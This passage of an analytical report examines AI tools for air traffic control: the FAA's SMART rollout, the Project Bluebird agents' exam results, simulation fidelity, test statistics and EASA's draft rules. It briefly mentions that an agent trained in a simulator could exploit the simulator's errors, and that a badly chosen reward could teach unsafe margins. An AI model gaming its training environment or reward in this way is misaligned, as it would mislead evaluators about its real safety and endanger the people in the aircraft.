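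Several people see a recommendation before it affects any aircraft, according to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026). FAA specialists in Washington analyse the system's output and send recommendations to the national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

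Three stages of review could catch many errors, but only if the reviewers at every stage check the recommendations themselves. If each stage independently catches half of the bad recommendations, one in eight gets through. If the reviewers at the second and third stages skip their checks because they assume the first stage caught the errors, half get through. A local manager may also know things that the specialists in Washington don't, such as which sector has an inexperienced controller that afternoon.

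A bad recommendation would usually cause delay or waste fuel. It could also reduce safety indirectly by sending too many aircraft into one sector. The controllers there would have less time to detect conflicts, even though they had no part in accepting the recommendation.

The public evidence of SMART's performance is thin. According to Ryan, the FAA says the system helped to reroute 180 flights in its first 50 days, or between three and four a day, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That adds up to 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons. People seem to be acting on some of the recommendations, and the FAA seems to consider the results useful.

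These figures are not enough to estimate how many errors went uncaught. The FAA would also have to publish how many recommendations SMART made, how many were bad, and how many of the bad ones its staff rejected. The savings are also hard to interpret without knowing how the agency worked out what each flight would have done otherwise, or whether rerouting one flight delayed another.

### What critics and officials say about SMART

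Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district is close to Washington, called for the system's suspension on the day it started (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA*, 2026). By early October, a conversation with FAA head Bryan Bedford had eased some of Beyer's worries (Graham, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, 2026). But a week later, Beyer joined more than two dozen lawmakers in asking the government to pause the tool.

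In their letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), the lawmakers complained that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. Several sources had also told them that frontline staff heard about the launch only days beforehand or not at all. The lawmakers warned that overworked people tend to rely too much on automated recommendations.

Some of their questions were about the information missing from the sum. They asked how the FAA had validated the models' accuracy, including in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages. They also asked whether staff can override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it, and whether the agency records which recommendations people accept and which they override. Such records would help in calculating c, but someone would still have to judge which recommendations were wrong.

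The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any nationwide use. Ninety days from the launch is 20 December, so the FAA announced the expansion 40 days before that period ended. Ryan notes that the announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. The agency may have done thorough tests without publishing them, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

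Officials describe the tool very differently. The Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, called it essentially "dumb AI" and stressed that controllers remain in charge, while Bedford predicted that it would be "transformational". The Jerusalem Post also reports that the Department of Transportation said the system does not actively manage aircraft in flight. Other critics doubt its usefulness more than its safety, arguing that it won't solve air traffic control's bigger problems (Rose, 2026, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*).

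Duffy's reassurance is partly convincing, because a tool that suggests routes and schedules is much less dangerous than one that separates aircraft, and controllers can use it without giving up any of their own checks. But "controllers remain in charge" describes who has authority, not how often reviewers notice a bad recommendation.

### The controllers' federation

The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) objects to making controllers supervisors of automation. IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group (JCHMS)* (2024) uses the slogan "We need technology that makes us smarter – not smarter technology." Its draft guidance calls for people to stay in control and for technology to strengthen their abilities instead of replacing them.

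Its main argument concerns what it calls the left-over strategy, an idea from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the remaining tasks to the operator. These are often the hardest tasks, such as taking over when the technology fails in a complicated and urgent situation. But an operator who has been passive until then may no longer be able to help the system recover.

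The federation also argues that designers can never foresee every situation, so aviation will always need people who can improvise. It therefore rejects scales of automation that end with no human operator, including one from the European programme SESAR. SESAR's roadmap expects controllers eventually to safeguard a system that runs by itself. IFATCA still credits existing tools with maintaining or improving safety and efficiency. It wants designers and controllers to develop new tools together, and to share responsibility for the results with managers and other decision-makers.

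A controllers' federation has an obvious interest in keeping controllers at the centre of the system, but that doesn't make the left-over argument wrong. The experiments in which people reacted slowly after automation failed give it some support. The argument about surprises is a good reason for a sector to have someone who can take over, but a weaker reason for that person to check every transponder code.

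CODA fits IFATCA's wishes in some ways, since controllers helped to design it and still make all decisions about separation. But the federation also criticises designs that automate routine work and leave people only rare, complex situations, and CODA moves a little in that direction. Routine tasks may help controllers notice aircraft and remember their plans for each one, so an assistant that took over most of those tasks could weaken a controller's picture of the traffic even if it made no mistakes.

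### Skills that fade without practice

Procter and Rouncefield consider two arrangements likely for AI agents. In the first, the agent controls the sector and the controller steps in if an action seems wrong. In the second, the controller runs the sector and the agent makes recommendations. They link the risk of losing skills mainly to the first, because a supervisor doesn't regularly use all the skills of a controller. The supervisor needs those same skills to recognise a bad decision and to take over when the agent fails.

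If hours spent supervising an agent counted towards the UK's minimum of 14 hours of controlling a month, a controller could meet the minimum with very little practice at making decisions. In a sector with ten conflicts an hour, 14 hours would include 140 conflicts. If an agent resolved 95% of them, the controller would resolve seven.

Skill loss would also raise the uncaught-error rate over time. Suppose controllers catch 90% of an agent's errors when it enters service, but only 60% two years later because they have had less practice. If the agent is still wrong once in 1,000 outputs, uncaught errors rise from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. Testing the software alone would not reveal this increase, because the agent's own error rate has not changed.

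These numbers are invented, and neither Procter and Rouncefield nor IFATCA measured how quickly controllers lose their skills. The experiments on automation failures don't show this either, because they lasted minutes or hours and mostly tested attention. The concern is still reasonable, and it also appears in several earlier studies that Procter and Rouncefield cite. But nobody yet knows whether 14 hours a month would be enough for someone who spends the rest of their time supervising.

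To protect these skills, Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating controllers between roles and continuing hands-on work. A provider could, for example, require controllers to work all 14 hours without the agent. For someone who works 80 hours a month at a sector, that is just over a sixth of their time. The hours would have to include busy periods, since practice with five aircraft does little to prepare a controller for 20.

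This gives providers another reason to keep some checks. Working out a solution before looking at the agent's suggestion may catch too few errors to justify the time it takes, but it also gives controllers practice. A provider could ask controllers to do this for a small share of conflicts in normal traffic, and more often in the simulator. It could also plant errors in simulator sessions to estimate c, although controllers who expect a test will probably catch more errors there than on an ordinary shift.

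## Testing an AI's performance before it is used

Before anyone relies on the tool, a provider deciding whether controllers can drop a check needs to know how often the tool is wrong. One way to start is to give the AI the same exam as human trainees. Project Bluebird has done this with two AI agents, and neither has passed.

### Machine Basic Training

Bluebird's test, Machine Basic Training, adapts NATS's five-month course for new trainees. Instructors on that course use practical exercises to assess trainees against 39 objectives, which follow from UK regulations. Over a year, Carvell and colleagues held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide which objectives should apply to a machine.

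The agents' exam covers four of the course's six competencies: safety, controlling, planning and coordination. It leaves out human factors, and also communication, because the agents send instructions through software instead of by radio. Some of the remaining tasks are easier for an agent than for a trainee, because agreements with neighbouring sectors are set in advance, the flight strips update automatically, and the agent never has to work out a solution with the next sector. An agent that passed would therefore have passed a narrower exam than trainees take, and trainees who pass still have to complete more advanced training.

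Developers can run their agents on about 30 practice exercises as often as they like, but they don't see the exam exercises. In the exam, the agent controls traffic in three 30-minute simulations while an instructor watches. The instructor grades each competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved, and writes a report justifying the grades. A separate assessor then reads all the reports and judges each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. To pass, an agent must be satisfactory in all four competencies.

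There is no fixed pass mark. A small, isolated error is unlikely to fail a candidate, but a pattern of errors may. Because grading relies heavily on judgement, the researchers checked whether instructors agreed. They replayed 19 scenarios, some controlled by trainees and some by agents, and at least seven instructors graded each one independently.

Kendall's W, which measures agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64. For *m* instructors, the average correlation between pairs of instructors' rankings is (*m*W − 1)/(*m* − 1). With seven instructors this gives 0.58, close to the 0.59 that Carvell and colleagues reported.

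That is far more agreement than chance would produce, but two instructors could still disagree about a particular run. The written reports let the assessor see whether a low grade reflects a serious error or a difference in style. Instructors graded the agents as consistently as they graded the trainees, so the agents' unfamiliar behaviour doesn't seem to have made grading harder.

### Results for Hawk and Falcon

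Hawk follows a decision tree whose rules the developers drew from training materials and interviews with experts. Falcon plans each aircraft's path as a series of points and levels, then repeatedly adjusts the plans to make them more efficient while keeping the aircraft apart.

| Agent and exam date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
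| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Falcon passed coordination because its developers required every plan to meet the agreed exit conditions. It scored lower than Hawk on controlling because it tended to choose highly optimised paths instead of the orderly, repeatable techniques the college teaches.

In January, Hawk failed to get three aircraft to their agreed exit levels. One missed its level by so much that it affected two other sectors. The assessor also noted that Hawk sometimes made short-term plans without considering the overall situation. The developers then changed its rules so that it identified conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft left the sector at the agreed level.

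Some of this improvement may be specific to the exam. The developers learned from the reports what had gone wrong in exercises they were not supposed to see. Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three exam exercises, so Hawk may have taken the same exercises twice.

Computing speed also affected the results. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the air navigation providers' trade body, Richard Cannon of NATS explains that the team had to limit how far ahead one unnamed agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and failed. Cannon blames a lack of processing power and considers the design sound. Controllers can't use advice that arrives too late, so providers should test the exact version they intend to use, on the same kind of computer.

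Neither agent learned its behaviour from data, so the results provide little evidence about agents that do. According to Pepper and colleagues, Bluebird has developed five mature agents, using methods that include reinforcement learning. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* proposes testing another design with Machine Basic Training and also assessing whether the agent's instructions use standard phrases and whether its reasoning is coherent. No results from a round after August 2025 appear to be public.

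### Failing safety without losing separation

The assessor reported no loss of separation by either agent. Hawk failed on safety because of six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance, although Carvell and colleagues don't say which round these came from. The assessor wrote that the unsafe clearance had "retrospective headings applied", which probably means that Hawk told an aircraft to climb or descend before giving the turns that made this safe.

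The order of the instructions matters because the second one may be delayed. If an aircraft starts 2,000 feet above another and descends at 2,000 feet per minute, it has less than 1,000 feet of vertical separation after 30 seconds. If another pilot is using the radio during that time, the controller can't issue the turn.

Counting only losses of separation would miss such errors, especially in this exam. The simulated aircraft follow the training college's performance model, which leaves out real-world differences in weight and piloting, so a plan with a very small margin can work every time in the simulation. Instructors make up for this by considering what would happen if an aircraft climbed more slowly or a pilot responded late.

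Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk as close to a passing grade and suggest that current agents are nearing human proficiency in routine scenarios. In August, Hawk passed three of the four competencies but failed the most important one. The exam also corresponds to trainees' first simulator exams, not to the work of a licensed controller.

### The digital twin

The agents took the exam in Bluebird's digital twin, a detailed simulation that can reproduce the college's exercises and real traffic over London. For real traffic, it uses records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, including radar positions about every six seconds and the clearances controllers issued.

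Researchers can give an agent control of one sector while the digital twin replays recorded traffic in the others. When an aircraft enters the agent's sector, the twin stops replaying the recorded path and simulates how the aircraft responds to the agent's instructions. A simulated pilot adds realistic delays, and researchers can make it misunderstand a clearance. Human controllers can watch on a display like the one they normally use, take over individual aircraft and replay the session afterwards.

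Replaying recorded traffic gives the agent a realistic stream of arriving aircraft, but those aircraft can't react to what the agent does. If the agent sends an aircraft into the next sector late, the recorded traffic there still flies as it did on the day of the recording. Researchers can avoid this by having people control the neighbouring sectors, although that makes each test more expensive.

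The twin also has to reproduce the exam accurately, because a small difference in an aircraft's path could remove a conflict the college had planned. Carvell and colleagues compared the twin with logs from 46 runs by trainees across the three exam exercises. The average error ranged from 0.17 to 0.26 nautical miles horizontally and from 10 to 37 feet vertically.

Instructors had suggested that errors of up to 2.5 nautical miles or 500 feet were unlikely to change the conflicts in an exercise. In the worst of the three exercises, about 8% of aircraft exceeded one of these limits, so the researchers checked by hand whether these larger errors significantly affected the exercise.

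### The argument for the twin's accuracy

Good results in a simulation are useful only if the simulation is realistic. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, are building an assurance case (a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence) for the twin. The overall claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for training and testing AI agents. Eleven narrower claims, in four groups, support it.

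| Part of the argument | Number of claims | Example of what the evidence must show |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 2 | Radar records have no large gaps |
| Virtual airspace | 3 | Replayed flights match the recorded ones, with no aircraft missing |
| Trajectory predictor | 3 | Simulated descents vary as much as real ones |
| Use with AI agents | 3 | Messages between the twin and an agent arrive complete and on time |

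The researchers also record their assumptions and why they chose each measure, so a controller or regulator who disagrees with the conclusion can identify the step they doubt.

One claim is that the trajectory model, which generates a range of plausible paths, captures how much Boeing 737-800 descents vary. The researchers compared how long simulated and real aircraft took to finish descending. The share of aircraft that had finished by any given time differed by at most about 16 percentage points between the two groups. A second measure, which reflects how far the simulated times would have to shift to match the real ones, was 31.8 seconds.

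Keane and colleagues have not set a limit for either measure, because a suitable limit depends on the aircraft type and the amount of data. This is reasonable in a research project, but without limits the evidence can't yet show whether the claim is true. A 32-second difference could be unimportant in a study of fuel use but decisive in a test where two aircraft cross during a descent.

The researchers have identified some weaknesses. Operational records sometimes list a clearance to "descend when ready" as "descend now", which would make a simulated aircraft descend too early. The researchers correct this by using radar data to find when the real aircraft began descending. The twin also doesn't support holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait, or instructions that take effect only when a condition is met. Good results in the twin are therefore weak evidence of how an agent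 would handle a storm that forced many aircraft to hold.

Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have shown that the twin is accurate enough. Their argument covers its accuracy and realism, not the safety of using an agent with real traffic. They assume that developers can assess the twin and the agents separately, but acknowledge that the two might interact in unexpected ways. For instance, an agent trained in the twin could learn to exploit one of the twin's errors, and would then do better there than in real airspace.

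Testing in a second simulator could reveal this. Other researchers can also look for weaknesses in Project Bluebird's *BluebirdATC*, an open-source version of the twin. The college's exercises remain confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the exam.

### What a short trial can prove

Even in a perfect simulation, three half-hour runs are too short to show that serious failures are rare. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in *n* hours is

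P(no failures) = e^(−λ*n*)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve for λ:

λ = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1.5 hours without a loss of separation, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/1.5, or two losses per hour. No provider would accept an agent that lost separation twice an hour, but it would still have about a 5% chance of completing the three runs without a loss.

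| Hours without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 per hour |
| 18 | 1 in 6 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 in about 330 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 hours |

The college has 12 versions of its assessment, and Keane and colleagues want agents to pass all of them. With three half-hour runs per version, this would give 18 hours of testing. Using all 12 versions would also make it harder for developers to tune an agent to one set of exercises, but the upper bound on the failure rate would still be as high as one failure in six hours.

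A limit of one failure in 100,000 hours would still allow a failure about every 83 days across 50 sectors open around the clock. Showing that an agent met even this limit would take 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, or about 34 years in one sector. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours.

Some requirements are easier to test. To show that a conflict detector misses no more than one conflict in 1,000, the detector must catch about 3,000 varied conflicts in a row. At ten conflicts an hour, that takes about 300 hours of traffic.

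Replaying the same half-hour of traffic many times doesn't help, because an agent that always responds the same way will produce the same result each time. The test hours also have to resemble the hours when controllers will use the agent. If developers change the agent during the test, its earlier record may no longer apply. Repeating old cases can show whether the new version handles them, but it can't prove that the overall failure rate has stayed the same.

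Hawk's six failures to ensure separation are more informative than its lack of losses of separation. Six failures in 1.5 hours is a rate of four per hour, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 8.7, so even this short trial shows that the problem was common. Nobody has measured how often Hawk's failures would lead to a loss of separation, and this trial can't show it. If one failure in 1,000 did, there would be a loss about every 250 hours.

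### Faster simulation and harder scenarios

Simulation can provide far more hours than an instructor could watch. Pepper and colleagues report that the twin runs a single sector about 50 times faster than real time. At that speed, one copy would need 250 days to simulate 300,000 hours, and 50 copies could do it in five days.

But the failure-rate bound would apply only to the simulated world. If one real hour in 10,000 included an event that the simulation leaves out, and the agent failed in half of these cases, it would fail once in 20,000 hours, five times the limit in the example. Its record in simulation could still be perfect, and simulating more hours would not reveal the problem.

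Instructors can't grade 300,000 hours of traffic, so software has to do it. Keane and colleagues describe a measure that checks whether aircraft would stay apart without further instructions, allowing for large uncertainties. This is much closer to an instructor's view of safety than a count of losses of separation is. Before relying on the measure, the researchers would need to check that it finds the same errors as instructors, including instructions given in an unsafe order.

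Developers can also save time by concentrating on difficult situations. Suppose a certain kind of storm affects a sector once every 1,000 hours, and the agent fails only in such storms. To keep its overall failure rate below one in 100,000 hours, the agent must fail in fewer than one storm in 100. If it handles about 300 different simulated storms without failing, developers can be 95% confident that it meets this limit. At half an hour each, the simulations would take 150 hours instead of 300,000.

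Concentrating on storms lets developers run fewer tests, but only if they know how common storms are and are right that the agent is safe the rest of the time. If storms are ten times as common as they think, the correct bound on the failure rate is ten times as high as the one they calculated. Selected cases also can't cover dangers nobody has thought of, so developers still need to test the agent on a large sample of ordinary traffic.

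Bluebird uses language models to help create scenarios. Keane and colleagues report that GPT-5, when given feedback on its mistakes, met all their basic requirements for features such as the number of aircraft and routes. For more complex requests, such as two aircraft in line with a third crossing their path, they propose that controllers judge the result. A scenario that matches its description may still not resemble real traffic.

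### Shadow trials

A shadow trial tests an agent on live traffic data without sending its instructions to pilots, so the agent cannot affect any aircraft. Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers* reports that Bluebird plans to compare the agent's decisions with those of human controllers.

The project has already tried something similar with recorded traffic. According to Aerospace America, an agent controlled flights between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers directed those in the sector above. The controllers then commented on the agent's performance. The magazine reported that live trials would follow in 2026, but no results from them appear to be public.

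Testing on live data would reveal problems that can be missed with recorded data. Messages may arrive late, and the agent has to use a wind forecast instead of a reconstruction made afterwards. Keane and colleagues also want the twin to warn an agent when conditions move outside the range in which its predictions are reliable. A shadow trial could test whether the warning comes early enough for a controller to take over.

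However, a shadow trial can't show directly what would have happened if pilots had followed the agent's instructions. If the agent would turn one aircraft but the controller descends another, the live traffic shows only the result of the controller's decision. Researchers could reset the agent to the real traffic after each decision, but this wouldn't test how it handles situations created by its own earlier decisions. They could instead simulate the traffic that would result from the agent's instructions, but the result would again depend on the accuracy of the simulation.

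Comparing decisions also takes a lot of expert time, because experts have to judge whether each difference is an error. If a sector needs 40 clearances an hour and the agent disagrees with the controller on 20% of them, 1,000 hours would produce 8,000 disagreements. Reviewing each for two minutes would take about 267 hours. Experts would also need to review some of the agreements, since the controller and the agent can make the same mistake.

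Shadow trials running around the clock in ten sectors would take about 3.4 years to provide 300,000 hours, and the developers could not substantially change the agent during that time. A shorter trial could still reveal common errors and show whether the simulated tests were realistic.

A shadow trial also would not show how controllers respond to the agent's advice. In Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026), a researcher on the project describes a possible use in which agents recommend clearances and the tactical controller judges whether they are appropriate. Testing this requires controllers who can see the recommendations and act on them.

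### NLR's method for testing people and AI together

Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, propose a method for assessing the whole operation instead of the software alone. Stroeve and Everdij work at NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. Their method has seven steps:

1. Agree on the aims and scope of the assessment, and on what counts as acceptable performance.
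2. Describe the whole operation, including the AI, other equipment, people's tasks and the procedures they follow.
3. List conditions that can vary, from ordinary differences in reaction time to equipment failures.
4. Combine these conditions into scenarios that could cause serious problems.
5. Assess how the operation performs in those scenarios.
6. Consider all the results together and rate each area of performance as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable.
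7. If the results are too uncertain, collect better data or use better methods, then repeat the assessment.

The method covers ten areas of performance, including safety, efficiency, security, human factors, resilience and legal liability. When the evidence doesn't support a single rating, the assessors keep more than one. For example, they can rate safety as "acceptable or tolerable" instead of averaging the two, which would hide their uncertainty.

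Developers repeat the process as a design matures. Early on, experts might discuss possible hazards around a table. Later assessments use realistic simulators and eventually the workplace itself. If performance is unacceptable, developers have to change the design and assess it again at the same stage. Once it is acceptable, they can turn the assumptions behind the assessment into requirements for the next stage.

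### The runway assistant at Alicante

Stroeve and colleagues tried their method on the runway-sequencing assistant that Kirwan had described. The assistant is a prototype built for Alicante airport in Spain, where arrivals and departures share a single runway. A machine-learning model predicts when each aircraft will land, and conventional optimisation software uses the predictions to suggest a runway sequence. The model was trained on about 1,000 hours of simulated traffic, with roughly 10,000 landings and 10,000 departures.

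When the assistant suggests a new order, the change blinks on the controller's display for ten seconds. If the controller does nothing, the new order stays on the display. The controller still has to give each clearance by radio, so the assistant can't send an aircraft onto the runway. But a controller who looks away for those ten seconds may miss the change.

One of the study's scenarios illustrates this danger. An arriving aircraft is first in the order, with a departure behind it. The assistant predicts that the departure has time to go first and changes the order, but an event near the runway distracts the controller. The controller later notices the new order, hesitates, and clears the departure too late. The arriving pilot then has to abandon the landing to avoid a collision.

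This can happen even if the assistant's prediction was correct. A test that measured only prediction error would count the case as a success, and a test of the controller alone would leave out the change that caused the confusion.

In a second scenario, the controller rejects the assistant's advice to let an arrival land before a departure takes off. Rejecting the advice may force the arriving aircraft to abandon its landing if the assistant is right, but lets the departure leave on time if it is wrong. A high acceptance rate is therefore not necessarily good, and testers need to know which advice was correct.

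The team looked for problems in several ways, including a review against 95 human-factors requirements and a structured discussion of hazards. Tower controllers also tested the assistant in eight sessions in a realistic simulator. They found it useful as an extra safety net and liked its clear explanations, but some explanations came too late. They also thought the assistant was sometimes too cautious, which made it less efficient.

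Stroeve and colleagues assessed seven of the ten areas. In the first round, they could not rule out any rating for the five areas they examined. By the final prototype, they had ruled out "unacceptable" for safety, resilience, human factors and accountability, but they could not rule out that rating for responsibility and liability, partly because a controller might be legally liable after following bad advice. They concluded that the assistant needed further work before tests in an operational environment.

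The researchers describe these ratings as illustrative, and some rest on little evidence. They assessed accountability and responsibility by interviewing one company director. They had close access to the project that developed the assistant, and have not compared their method with others. The study is therefore evidence that the method can find problems, but weaker evidence that it finds all the important ones. It doesn't cover generative AI or systems that continue learning while in use.

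Most of the methods took little effort. The hazard discussion took seven people one day, while the simulator study took eight people about 90 days. Finding obvious problems before booking a simulator could save a lot of time, but discussions can't measure how controllers respond.

In the most important test still to come, researchers would deliberately give controllers wrong advice and count how often they notice. This would help to estimate *c*, the share of errors that a controller catches. If controllers caught all 24 errors planted in eight sessions, three per session, the researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that controllers miss no more than about 12% of such errors. To show that they miss fewer than 1%, the researchers would need about 300 planted errors without a miss. They would have to spread these over many controllers and long periods of normal operation, so that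 errors stayed rare for each controller.

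## What regulators require

After testing an AI tool and the controllers who use it, a provider still has to persuade a regulator that the results are good enough. Europe's rules for this, which are still drafts, describe the kinds of evidence a developer must produce but mostly let the developer propose how good the results have to be.

### Why conventional software assurance does not fit

Software on aircraft has to meet the DO-178C standard, and ground systems have a close counterpart, DO-278A. Developers write requirements for the whole system, break them into more detailed ones and write code that implements them. For the most critical software, reviewers must be able to trace each piece of code to a requirement, and each requirement to code and tests. For example, if a short-term alert has to appear when two aircraft will pass within 5 nautical miles of each other, a reviewer can find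 the line of code that compares their predicted distance with 5.

This doesn't work for a neural network that predicts climb rates. The network might be required to keep its error below 300 feet per minute in 95% of climbs, but none of its million or so internal numbers implements that requirement, so a reviewer could read them all without learning whether the network meets it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier EASA study of neural networks, which found that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic".

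The same paper argues that neural networks break DO-178C's assumption that the same input always gives the same output. This point is weaker, because a network usually does meet that assumption once its developers stop changing it. The harder problem is that nobody can work out from the requirements how it will respond to an untested input.

### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's approach is learning assurance, in which much of the evidence comes from the data and the training instead of the code. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) describes it as the agency's equivalent of the assurance process for ordinary software. The steps below follow a tool that predicts climb rates, one of the worked examples in EASA's 2024 concept paper, but the details are illustrative.

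The developers first define the system's intended function. EASA suggests that authorities ask which decisions a system may influence and what people should not use it for. The climb predictor might support a planner looking 20 minutes ahead, but not last-minute alerts. The developers also assess how serious the consequences of a failure could be, because EASA asks for more evidence when they are worse.

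Developers must also show where their data came from and that the data represent the conditions in which the tool will work. They have to correct errors in the records, such as Project Bluebird's mislabelled descent clearances. The test data must be independent of the training data. If developers divide each day's flights at random between the two sets, both will contain flights from the same winds, and the model will look better than it is. They can avoid this by reserving whole weeks of flights for testing.

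Showing that the data cover the whole operational design domain is much harder. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence that the domain has no safety gaps. It suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each. If the climb predictor had eight inputs, such as level, speed and wind, dividing each into five ranges would give 390,625 boxes (5⁸). Dividing each into ten would give 100 million, five times the number of flights in Bluebird's archive.

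Many boxes describe flights that cannot happen, so developers can leave them out if they justify it. But testing one case per box is weak evidence that the model is reliable there. To show, with 95% confidence, that the model is wrong less than once in 1,000 cases in each of the 390,625 boxes, developers would need about 3,000 error-free cases per box, or 1.2 billion in total. In practice, they have to assume that the model behaves similarly in neighbouring boxes and find evidence for that assumption.

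The third step covers the learning process. Developers record how they chose and trained the model, including how they balanced the risk that a model that is too simple misses real patterns, such as the slower climb of a heavy aircraft, against the risk that one that is too flexible also fits random noise in its training data. The choice of error measure also matters, because training that only reduces the average error can leave very large errors for rare aircraft types.

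Developers then verify the trained model on data it has not seen. They must verify it again after converting it to run on the operational computer, since the conversion can change its outputs or speed. Engineers usually draw software development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for the data and training, which turns the diagram into a W.

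Robustness tests add noise, missing values and inputs from outside the domain. Human-factors work then covers the controller's role, including training, alerts, overriding the tool and recovering from its failures. The last step is monitoring, which continues as long as the tool is in use.

These steps specify what developers should demonstrate, but often not how. Werner and colleagues wrote their own framework for defining a tool's operating conditions because EASA gives no further guidance on doing so. An EASA research project on approving machine-learning applications has studied methods for testing data, generalisation and robustness. EUROCAE, the European aviation standards body, is also developing a more detailed industry standard, ED-324. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, EUROCAE was aiming to finish it in December 2026.

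### The AI Act and the draft specifications of November 2025

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies to aviation mainly through other laws. Its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation to require that later aviation rules on AI safety components take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Two of those requirements are directly relevant to whether a controller can rely on a tool. Article 15 requires systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it.

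EASA published its first proposal for putting these requirements into aviation terms, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that should maintain the current level of safety. The agency explained what it would ask of organisations in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*:

- On performance, they must define the tool's operational domain and use data that accurately represent it. They must also verify how well and how robustly the tool performs.
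- On intervention, the tool's explanations and design must let operators understand its limitations and "safely intervene when necessary".
- On monitoring, they must define measurable indicators, detect deviations and keep records that investigators can follow.

EASA's proposal would also prohibit safety-related systems from learning while in service, so developers would have to train them offline and introduce each new version through a documented change. It would initially set a firm limit on how critical an AI system's function can be.

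The ban on learning in service should help controllers, because they can learn where a tool is reliable only if it stays the same for long enough. But the ban could also rule out some useful methods. For instance, adaptive conformal prediction changes a tool's error margins in service without changing the underlying model. EASA would have to decide whether that counts as learning.

EASA's guidance used to place over-reliance under ethics, but Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show that the agency has moved it to human factors. The change is sensible because researchers can test for over-reliance by planting errors in a simulator. The slides still list a separate ethics objective on the risk that people lose their skills.

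The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must keep sole authority over decisions and that regulators should certify AI to the same standards as any other system. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical work. The demand for equal standards is fair if it means the same level of safety, but requiring the same certification methods would exclude almost every neural network, including one that only predicts climb rates and leaves all decisions to the controller.

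### Status of the proposals

None of this is binding yet. The consultation on NPA 2025-07 lasted three months, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The specifications are generic, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect them to the rules for each part of aviation, including air traffic control. At the end of May, EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* listed only one proposal from 2026, about aerodromes. The agency's September account of its AI work did not mention a second AI proposal among its publications.

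The third issue of the concept paper is also a draft. EASA took comments on it until 12 August and still called it "Proposed Issue 3" on its consultation page in early December. Concept papers preview future rules. The 2024 issue states that it is not "definitive or detailed guidance" and that following it does not guarantee approval, although EASA can use it in individual projects until formal rules exist.

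### What the third concept paper adds

Besides covering Level 3, or advanced automation, the new issue adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from stated facts and rules.

Reinforcement learning changes what developers have to check, because an agent learns from simulated traffic that responds to its own actions. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's blog post on the paper's opening chapters, the assurance process now covers training scenarios as well as data. Developers of an air traffic agent would have to show that the simulator is realistic and the scenarios include enough difficult traffic. The reward needs the same scrutiny, because a badly chosen one can teach an agent to accept unsafe margins.

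According to mefby, EASA's definition of AI distinguishes symbolic AI from traditional programs in which people write every rule. Hawk, one of Project Bluebird's agents, might therefore count as ordinary software because its developers wrote its decision tree themselves, even though it does the same job as a learned agent. Its instructions would be easier to trace to written rules, but it was not safe enough to pass its exam.

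For Level 3, the paper proposes two forms of oversight. In remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert, so safety depends on the system detecting its own problems. In delegated oversight, a separate automated system supervises the first and would have to be independent of it.

The paper also proposes giving credit for safety improvements. If a developer shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall, an EASA board could lower the required assurance by one level, except where a failure could have the most catastrophic consequences. This is reasonable because delaying a useful conflict detector also carries risk. But the credit would have to account for how controllers actually use the tool, including any checks they stop making.

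Andrew Mitchell of the pilot school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035.

### Rules that already apply to air traffic systems

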